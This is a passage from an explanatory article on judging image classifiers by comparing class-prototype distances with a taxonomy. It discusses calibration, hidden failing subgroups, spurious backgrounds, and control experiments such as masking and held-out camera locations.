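where the matrix Σ describes the scatter in every direction. In the example above, the distance between dog and cat is 5 for the accurate classifier and 2 for the other. A rank correlation would still miss the difference, so researchers would have to report the distances themselves.

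### Confidence, rare groups and unfamiliar pictures

Class distances are also a poor guide to whether a model's confidence is justified. Suppose a network with only two classes scores a picture 2 for dog and 1 for cat. The usual formula gives dog a probability of 73 per cent. Multiplying all the proxies and constants by 5 changes the scores to 10 and 5, and the probability rises to 99.3 per cent. If the network is right on 73 per cent of such pictures, it was well calibrated before the change and is badly overconfident after it. But the change does not affect the classes it predicts or the order of the distances between its proxies.

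An average can hide a small group of pictures that the network always gets wrong. In the one-dimensional example, suppose 95 per cent of the dog pictures have an embedding of 0 and the other 5 per cent, which show dogs in snow, have an embedding of 3. The dog prototype moves only from 0 to 0.15, so the network still passes both triplets, but every dog in snow is closer to the cat prototype than to the dog prototype.

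Researchers use purpose-built datasets to find groups of images on which a classifier fails. Waterbirds, described in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025), combines cut-out birds with photographs of land or water. In the training pictures, the background usually matches the kind of bird, but the test pictures also include mismatched combinations. Researchers then report accuracy for the worst combination, because a network could have good average accuracy and still fail on nearly every waterbird over land.

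A match with the taxonomy on training pictures may not extend to unfamiliar ones, and this limitation has a mathematical basis. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied two-layer linear networks like those in the theory of broad and fine distinctions. Suppose one corner pixel is black in every training picture. The weights attached to it then have no effect on any training embedding or prototype, so they could have any value. If a new picture has a white corner, those weights do affect its embedding. Braun and colleagues prove that the training embeddings in such networks contain no information about the error on a second dataset. Real networks are nonlinear, and ordinary training doesn't choose weights arbitrarily, so the proof shows that this can happen but not that it is typical.

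One kind of robustness does require particular distances. Networks that best withstand small random changes to their weights all have the same similarities between items. In one example these similarities follow a hierarchy, but that network had to output each item's position in the hierarchy. The result may therefore not support the taxonomy test for an ordinary classifier, which has to output unrelated labels. If its classes are equally large and no input is a combination of the others, the formula for these similarities puts all classes at equal distances, as in neural collapse.

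A network can also fail after it has found the right evidence. Bersch and colleagues examined ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides each picture into 196 patches. In 14.1 per cent of 75,000 pasted pictures, at least 20 patches indicated the correct class, but the network chose another. The correct class was nearly always among its top five guesses. They raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points by swapping the first and second guesses under certain conditions, but they had chosen those conditions using the same pictures. The swap didn't move any proxies, so no comparison of class distances could have detected the fault or the improvement.

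### Using a failure to find faults

The test is arguably useful even if it can't certify a model, because a misplaced class can show engineers where to look, as the link between the coral reef and the fish did. If a network places "wolf" closer to "ski" than to "dog", they can check how many of the wolf pictures show snow. They can then test whether the network relies on the snow by pasting the wolves onto grass and seeing whether accuracy falls.

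A mismatch isn't always a fault, since rescaling can change the distances between classes while leaving every prediction unchanged. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives another simple example, with four artificial neurons that respond to directions on a circle. Each neuron has its own preferred direction, to which it responds most strongly, and these are 90 degrees apart. If the preferred directions are north, east, south and west, the responses to north and east have a similarity of 0. Turning all four preferred directions by 45 degrees raises the similarity to 0.5, but another layer can read the direction perfectly from either set of responses.

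The test can also miss faults. When related classes share a background, a classifier that relies on that background will agree better with the taxonomy. Engineers who investigate only mismatches will overlook this fault, so they need to examine some of the matches as well.

### Controls

The simplest control for backgrounds is to compute prototypes from empty backgrounds and score them against the taxonomy in the same way as the untrained baseline. If they score nearly as high as prototypes from the complete pictures, the backgrounds alone could explain most of the agreement. Bersch and colleagues made 1,137 backgrounds, which would be too few for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but researchers could make more.

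Masking leaves only the object on a plain background. A better method is to paste the objects of every class onto the same set of backgrounds. Each background then contributes equally to every class, so shared scenery can no longer bring two prototypes together. Both methods produce unnatural pictures, so researchers can expect a somewhat lower score. The important result is whether particular classes move. If the dog stays close to the cat on every background, indoor scenes weren't the reason the two were close.

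Researchers can test a classifier on natural pictures by holding out locations. For a wildlife classifier, they would train on pictures from some cameras and compute the prototypes from others. This shows whether the agreement depends on the scenery at particular sites, such as a rock or feeding station. The test can't remove the effect of a background that a class has everywhere, like the water around fish, so it works best with masking.

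Lower accuracy on pictures with unusual backgrounds doesn't prove that the backgrounds caused the errors. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) raises this objection to CounterAnimals, a dataset split into easy and hard pictures by how accurately CLIP classifies them. The hard pictures are meant to have unusual backgrounds, but backgrounds caused only a small share of the errors, and many others were confusions between similar classes. To separate these causes, *Concept Regions Matter* changes one aspect of a picture at a time. Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, also call for studies that manipulate pictures to test a specific hypothesis.

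Scores for each branch of the taxonomy help show where the agreement comes from. Pictures often show animals outdoors and household objects indoors, so a network could separate the two groups by scenery alone, and that division could be enough to produce a high mean correlation. Scenery is less likely to explain why a network puts the lion closer to the tiger than to the wolf, although it could contribute if the lion and tiger pictures come from the same zoos. Researchers should therefore repeat the masking within each branch, especially for wild animals, since natural scenes misled the networks most in the experiments of Bersch and colleagues.
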